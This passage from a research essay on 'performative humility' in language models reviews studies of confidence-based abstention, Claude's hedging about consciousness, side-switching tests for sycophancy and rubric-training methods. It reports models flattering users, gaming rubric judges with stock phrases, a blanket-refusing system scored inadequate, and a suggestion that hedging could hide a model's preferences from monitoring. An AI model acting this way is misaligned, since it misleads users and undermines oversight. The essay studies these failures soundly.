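These numbers are invented, but the real models followed the same pattern. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on whether a model declined to answer as the other factors the researchers considered, including the question's topic and wording and how easily a search could find relevant information. The comparison matters because a model could have learned to decline certain kinds of question, such as those about obscure prizes, without estimating its chances of being right.

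In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. They calculated the average difference in activity between 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on other questions made it decline to answer less often, while subtracting it made Gemma decline more often. In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The models used their confidence to follow this instruction as the threshold varied.

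One weakness of the intervention is that the researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The difference they added therefore partly reflected an inclination to decline, so adding it was likely to change how often Gemma declined. They argue that the signal should come from the setting in which the model uses it. The second phase avoids this problem because it predicts declining from confidence measured when declining was impossible. Together, the phases provide strong evidence that confidence influences whether these models answer multiple-choice questions. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it declined only 4 percent of the time, so confidence may not have this influence in every model.

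Their results also give some support to the second claim, that what a model says about its confidence reports something real. In all four models, the verbal rating helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The rating was worse than the probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers also examined internal activity just before the answer and found that both measures captured only part of a richer signal.

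But a verbal rating is quite different from a humble sentence in a letter of advice. The model gave the rating on request, on a fixed scale, in a separate run, and with no reward for sounding modest. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity rather than the rating, so they showed only a correlation between the words and the decision to decline. Training on a wise-reasoning rubric could weaken that correlation by making humble sentences more common at every level of confidence.

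This may also be why the classical Chinese model looks so different. It produced its formulas unprompted and had no training to connect words with confidence. A model can learn that connection, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained GPT-3 to state confidence levels that matched its accuracy fairly well.

### Claude's uncertainty about its own experience

The most public dispute over performative humility is about what Anthropic's model Claude writes about itself. When asked whether they are conscious, recent Claude models usually reply that they are genuinely uncertain. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a 2026 forum essay, contrasts this with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both answered that they didn't believe they were conscious.

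The essay considers two explanations for Claude's expressed uncertainty. Anthropic may have rewarded expressions of uncertainty or penalized confident claims. Alternatively, Claude may have been given reasons to be uncertain, considered them in a setting where it could have reached another answer without penalty, and agreed. The essay supports the second explanation by citing the constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The constitution treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain but invites Claude to question anything in the document.

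Other evidence in the essay favors the first explanation. In describing how it shapes Claude's character, Anthropic lists genuine uncertainty about one's own nature among the traits it may want Claude to show. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the company aimed for Claude to express uncertainty that reflected the company's own. He said Anthropic would also want Claude's answers to reflect any independent perspective it had, but that training overwhelmingly shapes such answers.

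Section 5.8.1 of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is titled "Excessive uncertainty about experiences" and gives examples such as "I genuinely don't know what I am." To find the source of such statements, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a given output. The influential examples were often about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over consciousness.

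Anthropic considers some hedging appropriate because the model probably can't observe its own states reliably. But it describes the model's attraction to the topic as excessive and "in some cases overly performative", and writes that it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions. The forum essay takes this to imply that Anthropic had trained the model that way, and asks Anthropic to clarify. The wording allows that reading but doesn't confirm it.

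The two sides mainly disagree about where the sentences come from. The influence functions and Fish's remarks make it likely that training encouraged them, which would satisfy the first half of the definition of "performative" used here. The second half requires that the uncertainty not affect Claude's decisions, and none of this evidence tests that, since Claude could have acquired its uncertainty entirely from training and still take it into account.

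How often the hedges appear is ambiguous evidence. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 mentioned in 99 percent of interview responses that it couldn't distinguish accurate self-perception from pattern completion that imitates it. A caveat that appears in nearly every response doesn't help a reader identify which self-reports deserve more doubt. But if the model's access to its own states is equally poor in every case, the caveat belongs in every response. This argument doesn't justify the similar hedging in unrelated conversations that the forum essay describes.

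One reply to the essay repeats a suggestion from Claude Opus 4.6 that expressing uncertainty might help a model hide its real preferences from monitoring. The reply gives no direct evidence for this, and deliberate concealment would be a different problem from performative humility.

Researchers can test whether Claude's stated uncertainty affects its answers by changing the evidence it receives, since they can't change whether it has experiences. In some conversations, they could give it findings that its reports about a certain internal state are accurate, and in others, findings that the reports are no better than chance, then ask about that state. If the uncertainty affects its answers, Claude should make firmer claims when the findings support its reports. Researchers could also check whether the rest of a reply is consistent with its hedge. If Claude writes that it has no way of checking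 its introspection and, two sentences later, states flatly that it is content, the hedge has not affected its confidence.

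## Do acknowledged viewpoints and changing circumstances affect the verdict?

A language model can mention another person's view, and even describe it accurately, without giving it any weight in its advice.

Suppose Owen, who orders supplies for a hospital ward, writes to a chatbot, "My colleague Nadia found a mistake in my order on Tuesday and told our manager. The order was due to go out at five, and I was in a meeting and missed two calls from her. I looked incompetent. I want to make a formal complaint. Am I wrong?"

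The chatbot answers, "Nadia couldn't reach you and the order was about to go out, so she may have thought telling your manager was the only way to stop it. But a colleague shouldn't go behind your back, so you should make the complaint."

The description of Nadia's position fits the letter, but it undermines the advice, because someone who phoned Owen twice before speaking to the manager did not go behind his back. An adviser who let her view affect the advice might write, "She tried you twice first, so I wouldn't complain. Thank her for catching it, and ask her to text you next time." A judge with a yes-or-no criterion for perspective-taking would probably give both answers the point.

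Owen's letter includes the missed calls. If he had left them out, the chatbot would have had to guess at Nadia's reasons, and people are poor at this kind of guessing. *ASIDE* (2026), which is about couples in conflict, cites 25 experiments in which participants judged another person more accurately after getting that person's perspective directly, but not after being told to imagine it. When a letter includes little about the other person's side, the most useful result of perspective-taking may be advice to ask them.

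### Telling the quarrel from both sides

One way to test whether a viewpoint affects the verdict is to have each party describe the same quarrel. Nadia's letter would contain the same deadline and missed calls, but it would end, "Now Owen wants to make a complaint. Was I wrong to tell our manager?" Who writes the letter doesn't affect who behaved badly, much as the brother's age didn't affect whether the ageing mother should move, so a model that takes both perspectives should reach compatible verdicts. If it can only choose between "at fault" and "not at fault" for each letter, there are four possible pairs of verdicts.

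| Verdict on Owen, when he writes | Verdict on Nadia, when she writes | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | At fault | The model holds Nadia responsible whoever asks |
| At fault | Not at fault | The model holds Owen responsible whoever asks |
| Not at fault | Not at fault | The model sides with each teller, or thinks nobody did wrong |
| At fault | At fault | The model turns against each teller, or thinks both did wrong |

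This side-switching test comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, began with a one-sided comparison, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users decide who was in the wrong. When the forum had blamed the poster, eight models cleared the poster in 42 percent of cases on average. But a model may disagree with the forum because it has different moral standards, without favoring whoever is asking.

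In a later version of the work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers added the other side of the story to separate these explanations. They took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the person posting, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other party's point of view. Eleven models judged the two versions separately, with instructions to give only a verdict. The score is

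M = (1/N) · Σ aᵢ·bᵢ

N is the number of conflicts. For conflict i, aᵢ is 1 if the model clears the original writer of wrongdoing and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is defined the same way for the other party. The product aᵢbᵢ is 1 only when the model clears both, so M is the share of conflicts in which this happens.

The average was 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rates, at 15 percent each, followed by GPT-5 at 22 percent and GPT-4o at 40 percent. The seven open models ranged from 49 to 68 percent.

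Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model through its API, the connection software developers use, and through the consumer app, where they submitted every letter three times, each time in a new conversation.

| Model | Cleared both tellers, API | Cleared both tellers, consumer app | Earlier model from the same company, in *ELEPHANT* |
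|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 15% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | GPT-5, 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | DeepSeek-V3, 65% |

The two studies used different selections of conflicts, so small differences between generations mean little, but the models did not generally improve from one generation to the next. Three of the four models cleared both tellers about twice as often in the app as through the API, which most researchers use. Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, though their design can't confirm it. They suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate in the app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but that seems unlikely because the company's model did far worse through the API.

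These rates measure more than siding with the teller. A model that chose verdicts by coin toss would clear both parties in 25 percent of conflicts, more than GPT-5 did. Chance is probably not the main explanation, since the models in the apps gave the same result in all three runs for 91 percent of the pairs. Leniency is harder to rule out. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes forum verdicts that include "both to blame" and "neither to blame", but a model limited to two verdicts would have to clear both Owen and Nadia if it thought neither had done wrong. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing conflicts in which the forum had taken a side. Knowing how often a model blamed both parties would also help distinguish leniency from siding with the teller.

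*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short student project by Alexis Wang, found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If Nadia's version left out that she had never tried to phone Owen, a model that cleared her would be judging correctly on what it had read. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, a large correction that still left most of the effect. Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and found a rate of 49 percent, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Writing out the reasoning may have helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

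*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) puts two competing answers to a factual question into one prompt, as a bet between the user and a friend. A similar design could avoid the problem of missing details. A researcher could give a model both letters about the order at once and vary only which writer is the user.

### Sympathy in the text and sympathy in the verdict

These rates show whether a model's verdict depends on who tells the story. They can't show whether the model ignored a view it had just described, because a one-word verdict contains no perspective-taking. Cheng and colleagues also let the models answer freely. In 76 percent of conflicts, the models accepted both tellers' framing of what had happened. GPT-5 did so in 81 percent, but cleared both tellers in only 22 percent when it had to give a verdict. So the way a model writes about a conflict can be a poor guide to its judgment.

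The figures for framing are less reliable than the verdicts, because GPT-4o had to score the free answers. Klem and Peters found a kappa of only 0.29 between its framing scores and the labels that two human readers agreed on. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the same scores for recording whether a feature is present, so warmth counts toward sycophancy and a reply written to be cold passes. It regards the paired verdicts as a more direct test.

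A researcher could combine the two by having both parties write in, letting the model answer at length, and extracting the verdict afterwards. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable scheme for extracting the verdict. It allows for blame on both sides, blame on neither and an unclear answer, and the judge must give more weight to what the model says about actions than to any acknowledgment of feelings. Under that rule, the chatbot's kind words about Nadia would not count in her favor, because it still told Owen to complain.

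Cheng and colleagues rewrote the letters in the third person because other researchers had found that this makes models agree less readily with a user's stated beliefs. GPT-4o's rate of clearing both parties fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and the largest Llama 3 model's rate barely changed, from 67 to 68 percent. When the forum had blamed the person posting, GPT-4o accepted that person's framing 34 percentage points more often than human commenters did. Instructing it to generate two opposite perspectives cut the gap to 16 points. This suggests that laying out an opposing view can affect how a model treats the user's account, though a model can accept less of the account without changing its advice.

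Compatible verdicts alone don't show that a model gave weight to anyone's view. A model could follow the rule that people who go to the manager are always in the wrong, and blame Nadia in both tellings without considering her reasons. The researcher would also need to run the changed-fact test, for example by altering both letters so that Nadia never tried to call.

### What readers accept as balanced advice

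A simpler approach is to ask people which advice seems balanced. In an early experiment, described in *Move over, agony aunt* (2023), Howe and his colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, answer 50 dilemmas from ten well-known advice columns. Each of 400 participants read a dilemma with ChatGPT's answer and the columnist's, without knowing which was which. About three-quarters considered ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. The result held when the researchers limited ChatGPT's answers to about the length of the columnists'. Most participants still said they would rather have a human answer their own questions.

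One dilemma came from a marine biologist in California whose boyfriend had to move to the Rocky Mountains for work. She thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. ChatGPT suggested that the couple might find somewhere to meet halfway, perhaps a coastal town near mountains, or might have to put their careers first. It added that whatever she chose should feel right for both of them. The columnist scolded her for not considering her boyfriend's happiness and told her to try six months apart.

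ChatGPT's answer is kinder and would earn more credit for perspective-taking and compromise. Yet the boyfriend's happiness has a clearer role in the columnist's answer, where it is a reason for her to do something she had ruled out. In ChatGPT's answer, he appears in the phrase "for both of you", and the advice leaves every option open. (This is one dilemma out of 50, and the published answer has a cut in the middle.)

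Ratings like these can't show whether an acknowledged viewpoint affected the advice, because each participant saw only one version of each dilemma. To know whether the boyfriend's view mattered, a reader would need to see how ChatGPT would have replied if he had wanted to break up, or if he had written in himself. A model that always sided with whoever was writing could produce two replies that both seemed balanced, and a reader who saw only one wouldn't notice the bias. The human preferences that companies use in training have the same limitation. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were slightly more likely to validate the user's feelings and to be indirect.

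For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about ambiguous behavior, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. In 63 of the 72 answers, the models used words like "maybe" but organized the reply around one favored reading. They also made recommendations that assumed a particular reading in 63 answers, including all 18 about the workplace. The models built on the user's own interpretation in 36 percent of answers to first-person questions and 19 percent of answers to third-person ones.

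Those figures probably overstate the problem. One author did the coding, and the team did not measure agreement between coders. The coding standard was also strict. When Gemini suggested a direct but gentle conversation with a friend who had not repaid a debt, Yuan and colleagues counted this as assuming that the friendship was recoverable. But the user could also learn from the conversation whether the friend forgot or is avoiding her, so suggesting it can be a proper response to not knowing. It is more worrying when the model lists several readings and then gives advice that suits only one.

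### Naming the event that would change the advice

Acknowledging that circumstances may change can be empty in a similar way. "Things may change between you and Nadia" is true of any two colleagues and doesn't tie the chatbot's advice to any event. "If she goes to the manager again without trying to reach you, raise it formally" specifies both an event and the advice that would follow, so a researcher can continue the conversation to test whether the chatbot applies it. The chatbot should support raising it formally if Owen reports that Nadia has done this, but keep its earlier advice if he only writes that he is still furious.

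*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* is a framework from October 2026 for measuring this. Each scenario has six stages. The model makes an initial decision, then faces three material changes, which give it a reason to reconsider some part of the decision, and two immaterial ones, such as a more insistent request. The scenario's writers decide which changes are material, and what would count as an adequate response, before any model sees it. The table uses the paper's invented example about releasing research data and adds a column for a system that refuses every release.

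| Stage | New information | Adequate response | Is refusing every release adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The file contains records of individual participants | Withhold it and propose a checked summary | Yes |
| 1 (material) | A checked summary meets the conditions for release | Release the summary only | No |
| 2 (immaterial) | The sponsor demands the original file | Still release only the summary | No |
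| 3 (material) | An audit finds that someone could reconstruct records from the summary | Pause and investigate | Yes |
| 4 (immaterial) | Someone repeats the request more confidently | Keep the pause | Yes |
| 5 (material) | A review confirms that a corrected summary is safe | Release it within the reviewed limits | No |

Two rates describe how a system handles changes. The first is the share of material changes after which its response is adequate. The system that always refuses scores 1/3. The second is the share of immaterial changes after which a system keeps an adequate decision. This rate counts only changes that follow an adequate response, so a system gets no credit for persisting in an error. The refusing system scores 1/1 because only stage 4 qualifies. The framework uses the lower of the two rates, 1/3; the average, 2/3, would overstate how well the system handles changes. The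 framework also reports separately how often the decision changed, since the refusing system was adequate at stage 3 without reconsidering its decision.

Raters also score each response from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, including how it handles uncertainty and whether it considers the interests of the people affected. A score of 1 means the response acknowledges a consideration without letting it matter to the decision, as a performative marker does. Cautious words and lists of affected people earn nothing unless they affect the decision. To get a 4, a response must state what would reopen the question, if the scenario calls for this. The overall score is the lowest of the nine components, multiplied by 100, so fluent perspective-taking can't make up for advice that never changes.

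The proposed study has no results yet. The paper reports only computer simulations of its statistics and 71 evaluation records of chatbots' answers to five medical scenarios. Those ratings used an older rubric that did not define adequate responses in advance, so they can't show how well the chatbots handled changes. The planned study would include 24 systems, 256 scenarios and about 29,500 ratings of whole six-stage conversations. The scenarios would cover research, education, infrastructure and the allocation of resources within organizations. Quarrels like Owen's would be harder to include because experts would have to agree beforehand on which responses are adequate. The framework does, however, allow several sets of standards for one scenario.

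Developers could be tempted to train models on such a measure, but according to the paper, this would encourage models to game it. A model could learn to end every answer with a sentence about what would make it reconsider. The later stages offer some protection because the model has to act on the new information, but only if the scenarios are unfamiliar.

### When one side is plainly right

Some quarrels don't deserve an even-handed answer. Suppose Nadia had changed Owen's order herself and then blamed him for the mistake. Advising both of them to communicate better would be wrong and unfair to Owen. In cases of abuse, false balance can be dangerous, because a model that misses the violence may recommend a compromise. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) found that models differ widely in how readily they recognize abuse in accounts of relationships.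 A Llama model labeled 40 percent of the accounts as partner violence when both people were women, but 31 percent when a man was writing about a woman, although the underlying stories were the same.

This is a good objection to rewarding balance, and to a rubric that gives points for compromise in every case. It is weaker against giving a view weight, because an adviser can consider a view and find that other facts outweigh it. If Nadia changed the order because she was afraid of losing her job, her fear might affect how Owen should raise the matter, or what he should ask the manager to do, without making him any more responsible. The artificial-wisdom framework likewise gives no automatic preference to consensus or to holding back.

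In a clear case, a model passes the side-switching test by telling Owen he isn't at fault when he writes and telling Nadia she is when she writes, so this test doesn't reward balance either. In practice, the larger danger may be that models side with users who are in the wrong. Cheng (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulating someone.

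The test can't show which party is right, because a model that blamed Owen in both tellings would be just as consistent. Researchers therefore need an independent standard for clear cases. The forum's votes are a limited standard, since Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the votes reflect the norms of Reddit and, more broadly, of Western and American users. In cases of abuse or falsified records, people with relevant expertise could decide the verdict before the test. Researchers could then check whether the model reaches that verdict whichever party is asking.

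## Training methods that tie the marker to the decision

Rewarding a language model for humble sentences might make it humbler. People acquire many habits by acting a certain way before they feel inclined to, and Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things. In the diary experiments described earlier, people who practiced writing about themselves from a distance came to reason more wisely in ways they hadn't practiced. A model that constantly writes about the other side's view might likewise start to use that view in its reasoning.

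This argument depends on the practice including the act as well as the words. Suppose a hospital requires a new nurse to ask aloud, "Could I have this wrong?" before she gives each dose. If she checks the chart whenever she asks, she will probably still be checking it a year later. But if her supervisor only listens for the question, she may learn to ask it without checking. A judge that credits phrases is like that supervisor. The nurse has other reasons to check, such as patients who react badly to the wrong drug, but for a model in rubric training, its score is the only feedback.

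Another argument is that a language model writes each word based on the words before it. If a reply begins "You don't say why your brother objects", the rest, including the advice, can depend on that sentence. Johnson and colleagues discuss a theory that people make up reasons for what they have done, and note that even made-up reasons can constrain what people later think and do. A sentence that a model first wrote to earn rubric points might constrain its advice in the same way.

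For that to happen, the sentence has to come before the advice, and the advice has to depend on it. A developer can arrange the order by rewarding only considerations that appear before the recommendation. Making the advice depend on the sentence is harder. Suppose the model learns to start every reply with "Your brother may see this differently", whether it advises moving the mother or leaving her in her flat. The sentence then carries no information about which advice should follow, so the model loses nothing by ignoring it. Johnson and colleagues also cite research in which models' explanations did not faithfully reflect the reasoning behind their answers.

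### Rewarding the strategy and the advice together

To avoid rewarding outputs that please a judge for the wrong reasons, Johnson and colleagues sketch two training methods, but they have tested neither.

One method is to train the model in two stages, first to recognize when a situation calls for a strategy such as humility, and then to carry it out. A developer could begin by mixing letters like the one about the brother's unexplained objection with letters that only ask for a date, and reward the model for identifying the letters that leave out something important. Later training would reward replies that address the gap, for instance by asking about it before recommending a move. This should make the model less likely to write "I can't know everything about your family" to a woman who only wants to know when to give notice. But a model could do well in both stages without using the first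 skill to guide the second. It could recognize gaps when asked to and still recommend phone calls out of habit.

*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a system that learns to choose strategies for problems with a correct answer. A selector picks from 20 approaches, such as algebraic or probabilistic reasoning. A separate language model, which the training leaves unchanged, tries the problem once with each chosen approach, and the system returns the most common answer. Training rewards the selector for correct answers and for choosing few approaches. The selector's choice can't be merely performative, because it determines which approaches the other model uses. The paper calls these approaches perspectives, but they are ways of solving a problem, not people's viewpoints. The reward also depends on having a correct answer, which a problem like a family quarrel lacks.

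Johnson and colleagues also suggest having the model state both its strategy and its output, and rewarding only the right combination. A humble sentence would then earn nothing by itself, whereas an ordinary rubric adds up points and gives it the same credit whatever the advice. For the letter about the brother, the model would be rewarded for "find out his reason first" followed by "ring him before you arrange anything", but not for the same strategy followed by "move her in".

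If every training letter called for the same pair, a model could still memorize it, so the right pair has to vary from letter to letter. For the standard, Johnson and colleagues would compare the model with what a wise person would do, or judge whether its explanations are acceptable. Judging the explanations seems riskier, because a performative marker can make an explanation more acceptable.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a related reward for models that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the model's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, partly on whether the reasoning supports the chosen move, and applies a penalty for gaming. The training reward is the game payoff plus half of this grade. Checking whether reasoning supports a decision is fairly easy when the only choices are to cooperate or defect, but harder when the decision is what to advise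 a family. In either case, reasoning can support a decision without having led to it.

Johnson and colleagues also accept that training may never be enough for models of the current design. One alternative they list is software that pauses a model when its confidence falls below a threshold, then makes it try again or seek outside verification. Low confidence would then change what the model does, whether or not it wrote a humble sentence. But setting the threshold requires cases with known outcomes, which are scarce for family quarrels.

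### Rewarding "I don't know" as an answer

In a letter of advice, a humble sentence accompanies the recommendation. On an exam question, "I don't know" can replace the answer, so rewarding it means rewarding an act. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value, r, for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

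p·1 + (1 − p)·(−1) = 2p − 1

Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when r is greater than 2p − 1, or equivalently when p is less than (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 0.375 at r = −0.25 and 0.65 at r = 0.3. To maximize its expected reward, a model has to abstain on questions where its chance of being correct is below the threshold and answer the others.

The researchers used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on about 8,000 four-option questions from medical entrance exams, then tested them on about 100. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and instructed the models to answer only if they were certain. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

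| Model and value of r | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| Granite, −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 49% |
| Granite, −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 50% |
| Granite, 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 71% |
| Granite, 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
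| Qwen, untrained | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| Qwen, −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen, −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| Qwen, 0 | 0.5 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 67% |
| Qwen, 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |

At r = −0.5, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance of being right is below 25 percent, which is what a blind guess among four options achieves, and neither model abstained. The best result is Qwen's at r = 0.3, where it gave far fewer wrong answers. It wasn't abstaining at random, since 82 percent of the answers it gave were right, but it lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. That seems generous, since Qwen's answers after training at the three lower values of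 r were less reliable than the untrained model's.

Granite stopped answering altogether at r = 0.3. Always abstaining earned it 0.3 per question, slightly less than the 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.324 it would have earned by behaving as it did after training at r = 0. Once every reply to a question is "I don't know", all the replies get the same score, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

Granite had the opposite problem on mathematics problems without answer options. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03 percent of them, so its eight attempts at a problem almost never included an abstention for the algorithm to reinforce. Training at r = −0.25 raised its correct answers from 46 to 66 percent, but the trained model never abstained.

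The researchers therefore trained Granite to abstain before the reward training. It imitated a set of answers in which 30 percent, chosen at random, had been replaced with "I don't know". It then abstained on 39 percent of the mathematics problems, but got only 35 percent right. On the medical questions, the same imitation training followed by reward training at r = 0 led it to abstain 73 percent of the time, but 48 percent of its remaining answers were right, the same share as before any training. Granite had apparently learned to write "I don't know" often without learning when to, so a reader could not have used the phrase to judge which questions it could answer. The 48 percent figure is based on fewer than 30 answers, though, and with such a small test set most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

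*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also trains models to choose between answering and abstaining, using logic puzzles and mathematics. All of these questions have answers that software can check. No answer key shows whether an 82-year-old should move in with her daughter, and waiting a year wouldn't provide one, because nobody would know how she would have done if she had stayed in her own flat. A judge could decide which advice deserves +1, but then the reward would again depend on what impresses the judge. Abstaining is also rarely the best advice, because the daughter needs to know what to do next, even if that is only to ring her brother.

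A developer could write letters that leave out a fact that the right advice depends on, and reward the model for asking about it. This would apply some of the exam method to advice, but only for problems where experts agree beforehand that the missing fact is decisive.

### Making stock phrases less reliable

Without an answer key, a developer can try to make the rubric harder to satisfy with stock phrases. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. The reward is

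R = Σ m·w·g / Σ m·w

where w and g are the weight and the judge's decision, as before, and m is 1 if that step keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. All 16 replies to a prompt face the same selection, which always contains at least three criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from other collections. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising.

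Dropping about half of the criteria hardly changed the peak score but slowed the decline afterwards. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, Claude's score in medicine was 30.1 percent with dropout and 28.2 percent without it. In science, it was 57.4 percent with dropout and 50.4 percent without it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

The largest model improved most on context awareness, the medical category closest to fitting advice to the facts, where it met 44.0 percent of criteria instead of 31.3 percent. A model half its size showed almost no gain in that category. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run.

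Dropout should work best against tricks that exploit one or two criteria in a long rubric, but stock phrases can satisfy most of a short one. In the earlier example about the second-floor spare room, the formulaic reply met four of the five criteria, missing only advice that fits the facts. If each step keeps three criteria, four of the ten possible selections leave out fit. In those four, the formulaic reply scores 1.0 and no sensible reply scores above 0.33. In the other six, the formulaic reply scores 0.67, and a sensible reply can at most tie with it.

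Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same behavior. If three criteria reward the same behavior and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, that behavior goes unrewarded in only 12.5 percent of steps, compared with 50 percent if they are dropped as a block. Dropping blocks raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. With a longer rubric for advice, a developer could put all the criteria for markers in one block, so that in some steps only the advice itself would count.

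### Changing one fact in the prompt

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a medical example close to performative humility. A patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

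To see how common such mistakes are, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited responses and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. Deleting the generic statements instead left 93.1 and 95.0 percent of the credit in place. So the required content had some effect on the grades, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

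In this training method, the developers pair each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, and adjust the rubric to match. The model answers both versions, and the judge grades each answer against the rubric for that version. A model that ignores the fact will tend to lose points on one of the two answers.

For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. If "guidelines differ between regions" got 0.8 for satisfying the requirement, 0 for actually asking and 0.9 for support, it would earn nothing. (These scores are invented.)

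A small separate model also reads each answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain, except in the PubMedQA experiments, where each question already has a definite answer. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained often fails. It also rewords at most one unclear criterion, and keeps the new wording only if the judge then agrees better with reference judgments on other cases.

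The table below gives results for two of the four medical tests. PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, and the HealthBench-Hard scores measure accuracy in difficult health conversations. "Best alternative" is the highest score among three variants of GRPO that Fan and Yoon also tried.

| Test and model | Untrained | GRPO | Best alternative | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
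| PubMedQA, Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| PubMedQA, Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| PubMedQA, Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

Fan and Yoon emphasize MetaRubric's improvement over GRPO, which is as large as 20.4 points for Gemma on PubMedQA. But a different version of the training algorithm achieved most of that improvement without changed facts or evidence checks. MetaRubric beat the best alternative by at most 1.8 points in the table and did slightly worse in one case. Each result comes from one training run, and PubMedQA has only 500 test questions, so margins this small could easily be due to chance.

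Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a test with dental X-rays. The researchers didn't test removing the paired prompts, so it is unknown how much the changed facts contributed. The published scores also don't show how often a model changed its answer when it should have. The paired prompts are close to a changed-fact test built into training, so a model's answers to new pairs could have shown whether it had learned to use the facts.

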